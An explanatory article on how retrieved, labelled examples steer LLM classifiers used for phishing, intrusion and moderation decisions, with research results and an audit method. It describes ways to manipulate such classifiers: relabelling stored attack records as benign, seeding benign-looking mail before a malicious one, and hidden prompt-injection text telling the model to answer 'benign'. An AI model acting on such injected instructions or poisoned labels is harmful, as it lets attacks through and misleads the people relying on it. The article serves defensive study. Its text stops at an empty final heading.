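# How retrieved examples steer an LLM classifier's verdict in security decisions

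## How a retrieval-augmented classifier reaches a verdict

A retrieval-augmented classifier looks up past cases that resemble a new item and shows them to a large language model, which then labels the item. (A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.) In security work, the item may be an email, a network traffic record, a piece of code or a chatbot prompt, and the label is usually "harmful" or "harmless". An analyst or another program has already labeled the past cases, sometimes wrongly. The model reads these cases just before it answers, so they can change its answer, for better or worse.

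Several teams have built retrieval-augmented classifiers for security decisions. *Auditing Technical Security Debt through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (de Oliveira, de Menezes and de Oliveira) describes a system that matches Java code against 2,192 stored test cases to name the weakness in it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that detects intrusions by matching network flows, which are summaries of the traffic between two machines, against stored examples. For content moderation, *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that compares each incoming prompt with stored safe and unsafe ones.

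Phishing detection is the easiest use to work through by hand. Suppose a company uses a triage tool, and its security team has kept 2,000 old emails, 1,400 benign and 600 phishing. A new email says that the recipient's mailbox is almost full and that they must sign in within 24 hours to keep receiving messages. The company's own IT department sends similar notices.

### One email, start to finish

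The 2,000 old emails form the example store. Each entry holds an email's text, its label and an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the text. A separate, smaller model computes the embeddings and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar, 2026) uses 384 numbers per email, while the phishing detector in *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,536.

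When the mailbox warning comes in, the tool computes its embedding *q* and compares it with the embedding *v* of every stored email. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings position by position and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their vector lengths. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1. With only two numbers per embedding, (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against (0.8, 0.6) and 0 against (0.8, −0.6).

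The search then keeps the top-k, the *k* stored cases with the highest scores. The triage tool has *k* = 5, so the model sees five of the 2,000 stored emails. Five emails drawn at random would include 1.5 phishing emails on average, but the search selects by score, so the mix can range from all benign to all phishing. For the mailbox warning, it might return three old phishing emails and two genuine notices from IT, because all five are about full mailboxes. Similar wording is a poor guide to danger here, since a forged notice may differ from a real one only in where its link leads. De Oliveira and colleagues raise the same worry about code, where a neighbour can share the target's structure but differ in the property that determines its class.

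Next, the software assembles a prompt from an instruction, the five retrieved examples with their stored labels, the new email and a required format for the reply. Al Barwani and colleagues tell the model to act as a cybersecurity expert and give it the email, five similar past emails and reputation data on the links and domains. They require a structured reply with a decision (the verdict), a phishing score from 0 to 10 and a brief reason.

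The verdict is more than a vote among the retrieved labels. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), an early paper on this retrieval method, compared such a vote with GPT-3's own verdicts in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With a general-purpose embedding model, a majority vote among the nearest labelled reviews was right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3, given examples retrieved with the same embedding model, was right 92.0% of the time. After the embedding model was trained on sentiment, the vote reached 92.5% and GPT-3 reached 93.4%. So the model relies a good deal on its own knowledge, which the examples can supplement or counteract.

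### Learning from the prompt

A retrieval-augmented classifier relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set in training and stay fixed in use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the idea widely known with GPT-3. It typically used 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt ("few-shot"), and compared this with using one example or only an instruction ("zero-shot"). Fine-tuning, the older method, changes the weights by continuing the training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled cases. Some systems, including Class-RAG, combine fine-tuning with in-context learning.

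In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the model assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *C*, *x*) to each possible answer *y*. Here *x* is the item to classify, such as an email, and *C* is the context, which consists of the retrieved texts and their labels, *x*₁, *y*₁ up to *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ. The model takes the stored labels as input, just as it does the words of the email.

Why a model can use examples this way is still partly unknown. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether it learns something new from the examples or recognises a task from its training. Five years later, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms as "largely unknown".

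The practical appeal of retrieval is clearer. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) sorted search-engine and Twitter texts into benign ones and illicit promotion, such as drug sales and gambling. A model with 200 retrieved examples in its prompt scored 0.943 on F1, a combined accuracy measure defined at the end of this section. The best fine-tuned version of the same model scored 0.952 but needed 4,480 labelled examples. The store of examples is also quick to change. If the triage team corrects a label, the correction takes effect with the next email that retrieves that entry, but anyone else who can write to the store can change labels just as quickly.

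### What counts as steering

Steering is a change in the verdict caused by changing the retrieved examples while the item, the model and its instructions stay the same. If all five neighbours of the mailbox warning are labelled phishing and the verdict is also phishing, the examples may not have caused it, because the model might have reached the same verdict from the email alone. Testing for steering requires a second run with the same email and a different context *C*′. Steering is present if *p*(*y* | *C*, *x*) differs from *p*(*y* | *C*′, *x*). Most models answer with some randomness, so the test should compare verdict rates over repeated runs with each context.

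*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from outside security. A guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a holiday flat ran out after ten minutes, a close call under the written policy. Without past cases, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs. With three near-copies of the request added, it approved in none of six runs when the copies were labelled DENY and in all six when they were labelled APPROVE. The labels caused this difference, since nothing else changed between the two sets of runs.

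Steering is useful when it corrects the model's mistakes. Suppose the model on its own takes the mailbox warning for a routine IT notice, but the store holds three correctly labelled near-copies from last month's phishing campaign. Retrieving them could change the verdict to phishing. De Oliveira and colleagues report a similar effect in a test on 548 pieces of code. Their retrieval-assisted tool corrected 112 of the 162 errors that the same model made unaided and introduced no new ones. The tool also supplied security metadata and prompt rules, though, so the improvement can't all be attributed to retrieval.

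Bias is steering by wrong or unrepresentative examples when no attacker is involved. For example, a tired analyst may have closed last month's three phishing emails as benign. When the classifier retrieves those emails as neighbours of the new warning, they steer the verdict towards benign. The copying effect, a model's tendency to repeat the label of an example that closely resembles the item, makes this steering stronger. Correctly labelled examples can also cause bias. If the company has just changed payroll provider and the store has no genuine mail from the new one, every neighbour of a real payslip notice may be a phishing email.

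Manipulation means that someone deliberately arranges what the search will find. An attacker could send harmless mailbox notices for several weeks, wait for staff to file them as benign, and then send one with a malicious link. The model may receive the same prompt, word for word, as in the tired analyst's case, so telling bias from manipulation requires a record of who added each entry, when, and from what source.

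### Poisoning the store, poisoning the training data, injecting a prompt

Poisoning a retrieval-augmented classifier means adding or altering stored cases to cause wrong verdicts. The term also has an older meaning, which is tampering with a model's training data. Poisoned cases change the model's input at the time of the verdict, so the team can end the attack by deleting them. Deleting poisoned training data, by contrast, has no effect until someone retrains the model, because the data has already changed the weights.

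In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in data, such as a line of white text telling the model to answer "benign". This works because generative models take in data and instructions through the same channel, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The attacker can put the line in the new email, where it works without retrieval, or in a stored email that the search later returns. A poisoned case can mislead the model without containing any instruction. In the intrusion detection study by Apurba and colleagues, the poisoned entries are records of real attacks relabeled Benign, so a filter that scans retrieved text for suspicious commands would not catch them.

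NIST and OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, classify tampering with a retrieval store differently. NIST lists "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* counts tampering with embedding data as data poisoning, along with tampering with training data. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list has separate entries for data and model poisoning and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, so a tampered store could fall under either. A buyer told that a product resists "poisoning" or "injection" should ask whether the vendor tested it with a relabelled entry in the example store.

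### Counting the errors

Give the triage tool 100 new emails in the same proportions as its store, and suppose it answers as follows.

| | Verdict: phishing | Verdict: benign |
|---|---|---|
| 30 phishing emails | 24 | 6 |
| 70 benign emails | 8 | 62 |

The six phishing emails that the tool missed are false negatives. The eight benign emails that it flagged are false positives, so the false-positive rate is 8/70, or 11%. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are phishing, which is 24/32, or 0.75. Recall is the share of phishing emails that the tool flags, which is 24/30, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) = 0.77. F1 drops sharply if either one is low.

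Precision depends on how common phishing is in the test. Phishing makes up far less than 30% of the email in most mailboxes. With 50 phishing emails in 1,000 and the same recall and false-positive rate, the tool would catch 40 and flag about 109 benign ones, so precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.27. Hakim and colleagues tuned conventional trained detectors to a false-positive rate of 1% on older public mail, but the rate exceeded 20% on newer mail. They calculate that a hospital receiving 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

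Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The triage tool has an F1 of 0.90 for the benign class and a macro-F1 of 0.84. Macro-F1 matters most when one class is much larger than the others. In the network data of Apurba and colleagues, 97.47% of flows are benign, so a program that always answers "Benign" would be 97.47% accurate without detecting anything, but its macro-F1 over the ten classes would be about 0.10. A good average can still hide a weak class. The code auditor of de Oliveira and colleagues was right 90.88% of the time but recognised only 47 of 96 cases of weak randomness.

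Retrieved examples can push a verdict toward "benign" or "malicious", so false positives and false negatives need separate counts. Examples that push toward "benign" reduce false alarms but risk letting attacks through. Al Barwani and colleagues' store contains only legitimate emails, so any influence its labels have is toward "legitimate". On a test with 250 phishing and 250 legitimate emails, adding the retrieved emails and link reputation data reduced DeepSeek-R1's false positives from 55 to 15 but increased its missed phishing emails from zero to five.

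## Why a model follows the labels of the examples it is shown

Since GPT-3, researchers have studied how the labels of examples affect a model's answers, but mostly with film reviews, tweets and artificial word tasks rather than emails or network flows. Applying their results to a phishing filter therefore requires some extrapolation, and the older results come from models that few teams would now choose for the job.

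### Leaning towards a label

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label a new one as positive or negative. With the smallest version they used, which had 2.7 billion weights, reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. The researchers attributed this instability to three biases.

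Majority-label bias is the tendency to predict the label that appears most often among the examples. Even one example can cause it. When Zhao and colleagues had a model sort texts into 14 topics, adding one example to the prompt lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9% because the model kept repeating that example's label. Recency bias is the tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the verdicts were negative. Common-token bias is the tendency to predict words that were frequent in the model's training text. GPT-3 predicted the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test data were balanced.

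The order of the neighbours matters in the triage tool's design because of recency bias. If the software lists the five retrieved emails from most to least similar, the weakest match sits closest to the new email and gets extra weight. Reversing the list gives that weight to the best match. The choice of label words could matter too, since "safe" is a much more common word than "benign".

These biases usually shift a model's scores without changing their order much. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 classified too many reviews as positive, but raising the probability cut-off for a positive label from 50% to 68% would have made it right 94% of the time. Calibration methods try to estimate this shift and correct for it.

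*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts the biases by source. Vanilla-label bias comes from the label words alone. Context-label bias comes from the examples and the layout of the prompt, so it includes the majority and recency effects. The paper adds domain-label bias, which comes from the vocabulary of the items being classified. Given random English words, GPT-J, an open 6B model, rated "hate" and "neutral" about equally likely. Given random words from a collection of tweets used to test hate speech detection, it put the probability of "hate" at 0.95. On datasets where this bias was large, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing, whichever examples it received. A phishing filter could have the same problem with words like "invoice" and "password", which are common in genuine mail too. A team could check by submitting shuffled words from its own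 genuine emails.

Majority-label bias looked milder in a larger test. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, varied the mix of labels among eight examples in 197 two-label tasks, using Llama-2 and Mistral models. The mix made little difference until one label had only a single example or none. The choice of examples still mattered a good deal. The 7B Llama-2 model had an average F1 of 0.565 with the best of five sets for each task and 0.355 with the worst.

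But Reif and Schwartz drew their examples at random. With 70% of the triage store benign, five random emails would all be benign about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), whereas a search that matches a cluster of old IT notices may return five benign emails every time.

Accuracy can drop abruptly when every example carries the same label. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six models of 0.8B to 8B parameters, all of them base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Each model saw eight examples with one label, followed by an item from the other class. On a task such as telling dogs from cats by their descriptions, accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six. Qwen3-8B was still right 42% of the time when seven of the eight examples carried the misleading label, but never when all eight did. A single correct example reversed the collapse if it came last and had no effect if it came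 first. In one instruction-tuned model, a chat format reduced the accuracy gap between balanced and single-label examples to 18 percentage points.

### Do wrong labels hurt?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that wrong labels in the prompt do surprisingly little damage, less than one would expect if models lean towards the labels they are shown. The team tested six language models, including GPT-3, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered classification scores by only 2.6 points on average. Other changes did more harm. For example, swapping the example texts for unrelated ones lowered the scores of several models by 3 to 16 points. The team therefore concluded that examples help mainly by showing which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

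Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the average hid large differences between tasks. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels that they made wrong. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with all-correct labels was as much as 80 points higher than with all-wrong ones. (Min and colleagues had themselves seen GPT-J lose nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.)

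Majority-label bias may explain some of the largest gaps. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, flipping every label turns a set of examples labelled mostly harmless into one labelled mostly hateful. Security data is usually imbalanced in the same way. Yoo and colleagues tested for this bias by balancing the examples on the imbalanced datasets. The loss per percentage point of wrong labels was then 0.19 points for GPT-NeoX, an open 20B model, and 0.31 for GPT-J, so the pairing of texts and labels also mattered. They also found that wrong labels did the least harm on tasks the models could barely do, and that a detailed task description in the prompt reduced the harm.

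Min and colleagues had drawn their examples at random. The most important result for retrieval comes from *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022), which compared random examples with the nearest neighbours of each item, using GPT-J on three sets of reviews. With random examples, label quality again made little difference. On product reviews, GPT-J scored 84.4 with correct labels and 82.3 with random ones. With nearest neighbours, random labels clearly hurt performance, which Lyu and colleagues named the copying effect.

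They saw the effect again when they gave random labels to sentences from a large text collection. On the product reviews, GPT-J scored 73.2 with no examples, 77.8 with randomly chosen sentences and 62.1 with the nearest ones. The size of the effect varied, and averaged over six datasets, the nearest sentences did only about two points worse than random ones.

One direct test put an exact copy of the item among the examples. When the copy carried the correct label, GPT-J's verdict matched it 90.8% of the time and GPT-NeoX's 94.2%. When the copy carried the wrong label, GPT-J still followed it 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%. Changing that one label therefore raised GPT-J's error rate from about 9% to 74%. Both models scored how probable the item's text was under each label, a method called channel inference, whereas a modern triage tool asks the model for the label. The exact rates may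 not carry over to such tools, but Yoo and colleagues found that channel inference tends to make models less sensitive to wrong labels, so the method probably did not create the effect.

The two findings are compatible because the examples were chosen differently. A random draw from a dataset rarely includes a near-copy of the item being classified, whereas a similarity search favors near-copies, whose labels the model is most likely to repeat. The problem is worse for email because phishing campaigns and IT departments both reuse templates. The reassuring result of Min and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how a retrieval-augmented classifier will behave.

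### A log-odds illustration

Some simple arithmetic shows how a few copied labels can reverse a verdict. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers "phishing". The log-odds are

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)).

Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and positive values favour phishing. Suppose the mailbox warning on its own gives *L* = +1.0, or 73%. The search then returns three near-copies that a tired analyst closed as benign, and each one subtracts 0.8:

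*L* = 1.0 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4, so *p* = 20%.

A more blatant phishing email might start with log-odds of +4.0. The same three examples would lower them, but not enough to change the verdict.

| Near-copies labelled benign | Mailbox warning | Blatant phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 (73%) | +4.0 (98%) |
| 1 | +0.2 (55%) | +3.2 (96%) |
| 2 | −0.6 (35%) | +2.4 (92%) |
| 3 | −1.4 (20%) | +1.6 (83%) |

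Close calls are the most exposed, and they are also the cases where a team most wants help from past examples.

Adding log-odds is the correct way to combine independent pieces of evidence, but these three labels are not independent. If one analyst closed all three emails in the same minute, the labels amount to a single judgement, and a careful reader would count them once.

### Evidence about the task

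One theory of in-context learning takes the idea of evidence literally. The model has met many tasks in training, and the examples help it infer which one it now faces. If *t* stands for a possible task, then in the notation used earlier for the item *x* and the context *C*,

*p*(*y* | *C*, *x*) = Σₜ *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*) *p*(*t* | *C*, *x*).

The first factor is the answer that each task would lead to, and the second is the probability of that task given the prompt. Lin and Lee (2024) used this approach in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* to explain why random labels can be harmless. With few examples, the model can identify a familiar task, such as sorting reviews by sentiment, from the texts and label words, and it applies what it already knows. They call this "task retrieval". With many examples, the model shifts to what they call "task learning" and starts to fit the labels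 themselves, including the wrong ones.

Lin and Lee's mathematics assumes an ideal predictor and simple linear tasks. It predicts that random labels should do little harm at first and more as the examples accumulate, and they observed this in Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4. Scattered labelling errors may therefore do more harm to a classifier that puts 200 examples in the prompt, like that of Wu and colleagues, than tests with 16 examples suggest.

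Liu disputes the Bayesian account. When the examples carried varied nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to the correct answer, "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would treat random nonsense as uninformative and fall back on sensible answers. The argument is not decisive, because a Bayesian learner could also infer that this odd task takes its answers from the labels shown. Also, in a four-label version of the task, the models gave the correct word a probability of 0.2% or less even without examples.

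### Heads that copy labels

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes. Other researchers have looked for the parts of the model that do the computing, mainly among its attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the prompt to later ones. One type, the induction head, continues repeated patterns. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that if A was followed by B earlier in the prompt and A appears again, the head predicts B. In a classifier, A is an example's text, B is its label, and the new item corresponds to the second A.

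This suggests that a model finds the most similar examples and copies their labels, but copying can't explain every answer. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that models sometimes give a correct label that none of the examples carries. In Liu's data, Qwen3-8B still recognised 46% of the dogs when no example was labelled "dog", down from 92% with balanced labels.

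*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. It studies three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which were given up to 12 labelled sentences and then a new one. In the middle layers, some attention heads record, at each label's position, the class of the sentence before it. In later layers, about 90 "reader" heads compare the class of the new sentence with those records and copy the labels whose records match. About two dozen "brake" heads make the model less likely to choose whichever label came last.

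To show that these heads cause the behaviour, Gao and Gao disabled them in one of the models, Qwen3-4B. Disabling 20 of the reader heads lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.74, while disabling 20 random heads changed them by only 0.02. When the brake heads were disabled, the model favoured the most recent label, which could explain the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues saw in GPT-3. Even with the brake heads active, reordering the examples changed the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the prompts.

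The readers match examples by class rather than by wording. Replacing an example with another sentence of the same class changed the log-odds by only 0.08, while replacing it with a sentence of the other class, under the same label, lowered them by 2.87. For the mailbox warning, this suggests that if the model represents forged and genuine notices as the same kind of text, the readers will copy labels from either. This remains a conjecture because Gao and Gao did not test emails, long prompts or models above 8B.

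Their measurements also suggest that further copies probably add less than the first few, which the log-odds illustration doesn't capture. Each reader head has a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching examples. One head gave them 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Liu's results with Qwen3-8B went the other way, with a collapse at the eighth example, so a real model's response to each additional copy can be flatter or steeper than the illustration's straight line.

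Several studies suggest that the example labels override the model's own answer in the late layers. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which models reached true answers in early layers and switched to false ones in late layers, where "false induction heads" copied them from the examples. Liu decoded the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B and found the right answer almost 100% of the time in the middle layers. When all the examples carried the other label, the right answer could no longer be decoded by layer 14. With balanced labels the figure also dropped, to 49%, so misleading labels account for only part of the loss.

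*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern when some examples contradict the others. The models represented both the correct and the corrupted rule before settling on one in the late layers, and masking the attention heads responsible improved performance by more than 10%. A wrong verdict therefore doesn't show that the model failed to represent the correct rule. Most buyers of a commercial model can't mask heads, though, because they don't have access to the model's internals.

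### Larger models

Small models tend to stick to what the label words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels of the examples, so that "positive" marked negative texts and "negative" marked positive ones. As they reversed more labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. This is far below chance, which means the model had learned the reversed rule. Smaller models mostly stayed at or above chance. So did every model in the original GPT-3 family, which may explain why Yoo and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3, saw sensitivity to wrong labels level off from 6B parameters upwards.

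Instruction tuning made the model less likely to follow reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% accuracy when shown them, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise concluded that small models cannot flip the meaning of their labels.

In one family of base models, Qwen3, Gao and Gao split the log-odds into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows the ordinary meaning of the label words. When the labels are reversed, the two parts favor opposite answers, and the difference between them determines the model's answer. The last column below converts the average difference into a probability.

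| Model size | Pull of the examples | Pull of word meaning | Difference | Chance of following reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 | 53% |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 | 59% |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 | 74% |

Both pulls grow with model size, but the examples' pull grows faster. Instruction tuning made both pulls about 2.5 times as strong in the 4B model, so their ratio barely changed.

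Reversing every label gives a model a consistent new rule to learn, whereas the errors in a real example store are usually scattered or confined to one campaign. Larger models may not be better at telling these cases apart. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that size alone did not reliably enable models, even at the frontier, to tell when examples should override what they know about the world. Yao and colleagues also used a current model when they reversed refund decisions by relabelling three near-copies.

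## Testing whether retrieved examples change the verdict

A team can measure how strongly stored labels steer its own classifier. Yao and colleagues, whose hot-water refund request appeared earlier, propose an audit for systems that show a language model past cases next to a written policy. The audit only requires changing the prompt and counting the answers, so it also works on a commercial model. Their results show how current models treat past cases, but the percentages come from approvals of refund, warranty and claim requests and may not carry over to phishing emails or network flows.

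### The audit procedure

1. Select close calls. Run each candidate item several times without examples and keep those that the model decides both ways. Yao and colleagues kept requests that the model approved in 25% to 75% of runs.
2. Write near-copies on each side. Change a few facts so that the rules clearly call for approval in some copies and for denial in others. In one deny-side copy of the hot-water request, the guest complains three weeks after checkout. In one approve-side copy, the flat has no hot water at all during a winter stay.
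3. Swap one part at a time. Show the model the near-copies from one side with APPROVE labels, then with DENY labels, then with no labels. Do the same with the other side.
4. Repeat with a real retriever. Let the search choose cases from the store, and compare the verdicts under the stored labels with the verdicts after flipping every label.

The third step separates the influence of a stored case's text from that of its label. In a well-kept store the two agree, so ordinary use can't show which of them changed the verdict.

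### Three measures

Let *y*(*f*, *l*) be the approval rate across all items and runs when the examples have facts *f* and labels *l*. The label effect is

*L* = ½ [*y*(approve-side, APPROVE) − *y*(approve-side, DENY) + *y*(deny-side, APPROVE) − *y*(deny-side, DENY)].

(This *L* has nothing to do with the log-odds in the earlier illustration.) A positive *L* means that verdicts move towards the labels. The facts contrast uses only the examples without labels:

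*F* = *y*(approve-side, none) − *y*(deny-side, none).

The propagation measure *W* covers the retriever test. For each item *i*, let *s*ᵢ be +1 if most of the flipped labels in the prompt are APPROVE and −1 if most are DENY. Then

*W* = the average over items of *s*ᵢ × [*y*ᵢ(flipped labels) − *y*ᵢ(stored labels)].

The sign *s*ᵢ is there because flipping the store pushes some items up and others down. Without it, the two would cancel.

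Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Best Buy and Southwest Airlines, and wrote 310 requests to be decided under them with help from an AI assistant. They used as test items the 65 requests on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave both verdicts. Each test item had three near-copies for each verdict. Three people who had not written the material judged 70 of the near-copies using only the policy, and their consensus matched the intended answer for all 70.

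DeepSeek then decided each request six times under each condition, which gives 390 decisions per cell. Without examples it approved 51.5%.

| Near-copies shown | Approved when they are marked DENY | Approved when they are unlabelled | Approved when they are marked APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve-side | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Deny-side | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

The label effect is ½ [(40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)] = +39.1 points. The facts contrast is 34.6 − 58.5, or −23.8 points when calculated from unrounded values, so DeepSeek approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval.

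The table also shows why a simpler test, comparing only correctly labelled examples, would understate their effect. Approval is 40.0% with approve-side cases marked APPROVE and 32.1% with deny-side cases marked DENY. The gap is only about 8 points because two much larger effects partly cancel, so the examples would look nearly harmless to an operator who ran only this test.

### Seven models

Yao and colleagues gave the same 65 requests to three Claude and three GPT models, with three runs per condition. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, called the "same-rule" set. Each of these changes only the facts relevant to the rule that makes the request a close call. All figures are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

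| Model | *L*, original copies | *L*, same-rule copies | *F*, original copies | *F*, same-rule copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 (28.7 to 49.0) | +51.9 (40.6 to 60.9) | −23.8 (−37.0 to −12.5) | −12.1 (−27.1 to 2.9) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 (20.1 to 35.6) | +31.3 (22.2 to 39.0) | −22.1 (−32.3 to −12.6) | −13.3 (−24.0 to −2.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 (2.2 to 21.5) | +23.1 (13.6 to 30.2) | −27.2 (−38.9 to −15.9) | −31.3 (−42.1 to −18.8) |
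| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (−9.0 to 0.0) | −3.6 (−9.3 to 3.7) | −19.0 (−28.1 to −9.6) | −40.5 (−50.7 to −29.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 (9.4 to 34.9) | +36.4 (26.3 to 44.8) | −19.5 (−32.8 to −7.2) | −30.3 (−46.9 to −11.3) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (−3.1 to 10.8) | +2.3 (−3.0 to 8.5) | −12.8 (−24.2 to −4.2) | −25.1 (−40.6 to −10.2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (−7.7 to 1.9) | −7.9 (−12.1 to −4.3) | −27.2 (−44.8 to −11.6) | −41.0 (−55.3 to −24.8) |

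DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna followed the labels. The audit detected no positive label effect in Opus, Terra or Sol, and Sol moved away from the labels with the same-rule copies. The earlier experiments with reversed labels showed the opposite trend, with larger models following the examples more. The prompts may explain the difference, since here the model also had written rules to apply. The Claude and GPT tiers also differ in more than size, so the table can't show that size protects the larger models.

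The labels did not influence Opus's or Sol's verdicts on the requests that were close calls for DeepSeek. These requests may have been easy for both models, and Sol matched the human consensus in 94.9% of decisions without examples. But that doesn't explain the result for Sol, because unlabelled facts moved its verdicts on the same requests by 27 to 41 points.

An average near zero can also hide opposite shifts. If labels pull ten emails towards "phishing" by 30 points and push ten others away by 30, *L* is zero even though twenty verdicts are unstable. This may have happened with Opus. With the same-rule copies, APPROVE labels raised its approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. With three runs per condition, chance alone would produce some shifts in both directions, so a team that sees this pattern should rerun the items that moved before drawing conclusions.

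It is also useful to split *L* by label. Compared with the same examples unlabelled, DENY labels lowered DeepSeek's approval by 27.3 points on average, while APPROVE labels raised it by only 11.8. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) shows that the imbalance can also favour acceptance, using a model that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When more of its examples were marked Yes, its acceptances inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark, while an equal skew towards No left it close to the human consensus. Evaluating a phishing filter requires this breakdown for the same reason that it requires separate counts of false positives and false negatives.

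### When similar facts push the other way

The negative *F* is the stranger result. In the hot-water case, DeepSeek approved the refund in all six runs when shown unlabelled deny-side cases and in none when shown unlabelled approve-side cases. The approve-side cases involved flats with no running water or no hot water at all, and next to them DeepSeek's stated reason called having ten minutes of hot water "a minor inconvenience".

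Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. One, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model works out from the approve-side cases what the new request lacks, whether or not the rules make that feature decisive. The other is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the standard the model applies to the new request. They compared the facts contrast for requests that people would approve and requests that people would deny. It was −24.6 points in one group and −25.0 in the other, so the comparison does not support one explanation over the other.

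Either way, the practical risk for a security team is that retrieving three blatant phishing emails could make a subtle one look harmless by comparison, even though all three are labelled correctly. Removing the labels wouldn't make the examples neutral. With the same-rule copies, unlabelled approve-side cases lowered approval in all seven models compared with a search that returned nothing.

### Instructions, reasoning and weaker matches

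Telling DeepSeek not to trust the labels reduced their effect but did not eliminate it. In a fresh run without any warning, the label effect was +39.0 points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the verdict lowered it to +21.8 (9.2 to 34.6). A blunter instruction not to rely on recorded decisions lowered it only to +29.1 (16.8 to 41.9).

Written reasoning before the answer reduced the label effect somewhat. On a separate set of 34 requests under invented policies, the effect was +55.1 points with DeepSeek's thinking mode off and +37.5 (25.8 to 50.0) with it on. With no examples, thinking also cut the approval rate from 54.4% to 25.0%, so part of the drop may come from the model becoming stricter in general. How the examples were delivered made little difference, with the effect staying between 40.8 and 46.3 points whether they came as a user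 message, an assistant message or the output of a lookup tool.

Similarity between the examples and the request mattered far more. Yao and colleagues gave each request the near-copies of a different request under the same policy, which they call donor cases. The label effect fell from +39.6 points (29.8 to 49.0) with the request's own near-copies to +6.3 (−1.4 to 14.0) with donor cases. This fits the copying effect in older models. An audit using random cases from the store would therefore miss most of the label effect. The facts contrast shrank less, from −30.3 points with the request's own near-copies to −16.7 (−29.7 to −2.7) with donor cases.

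### With a real retriever

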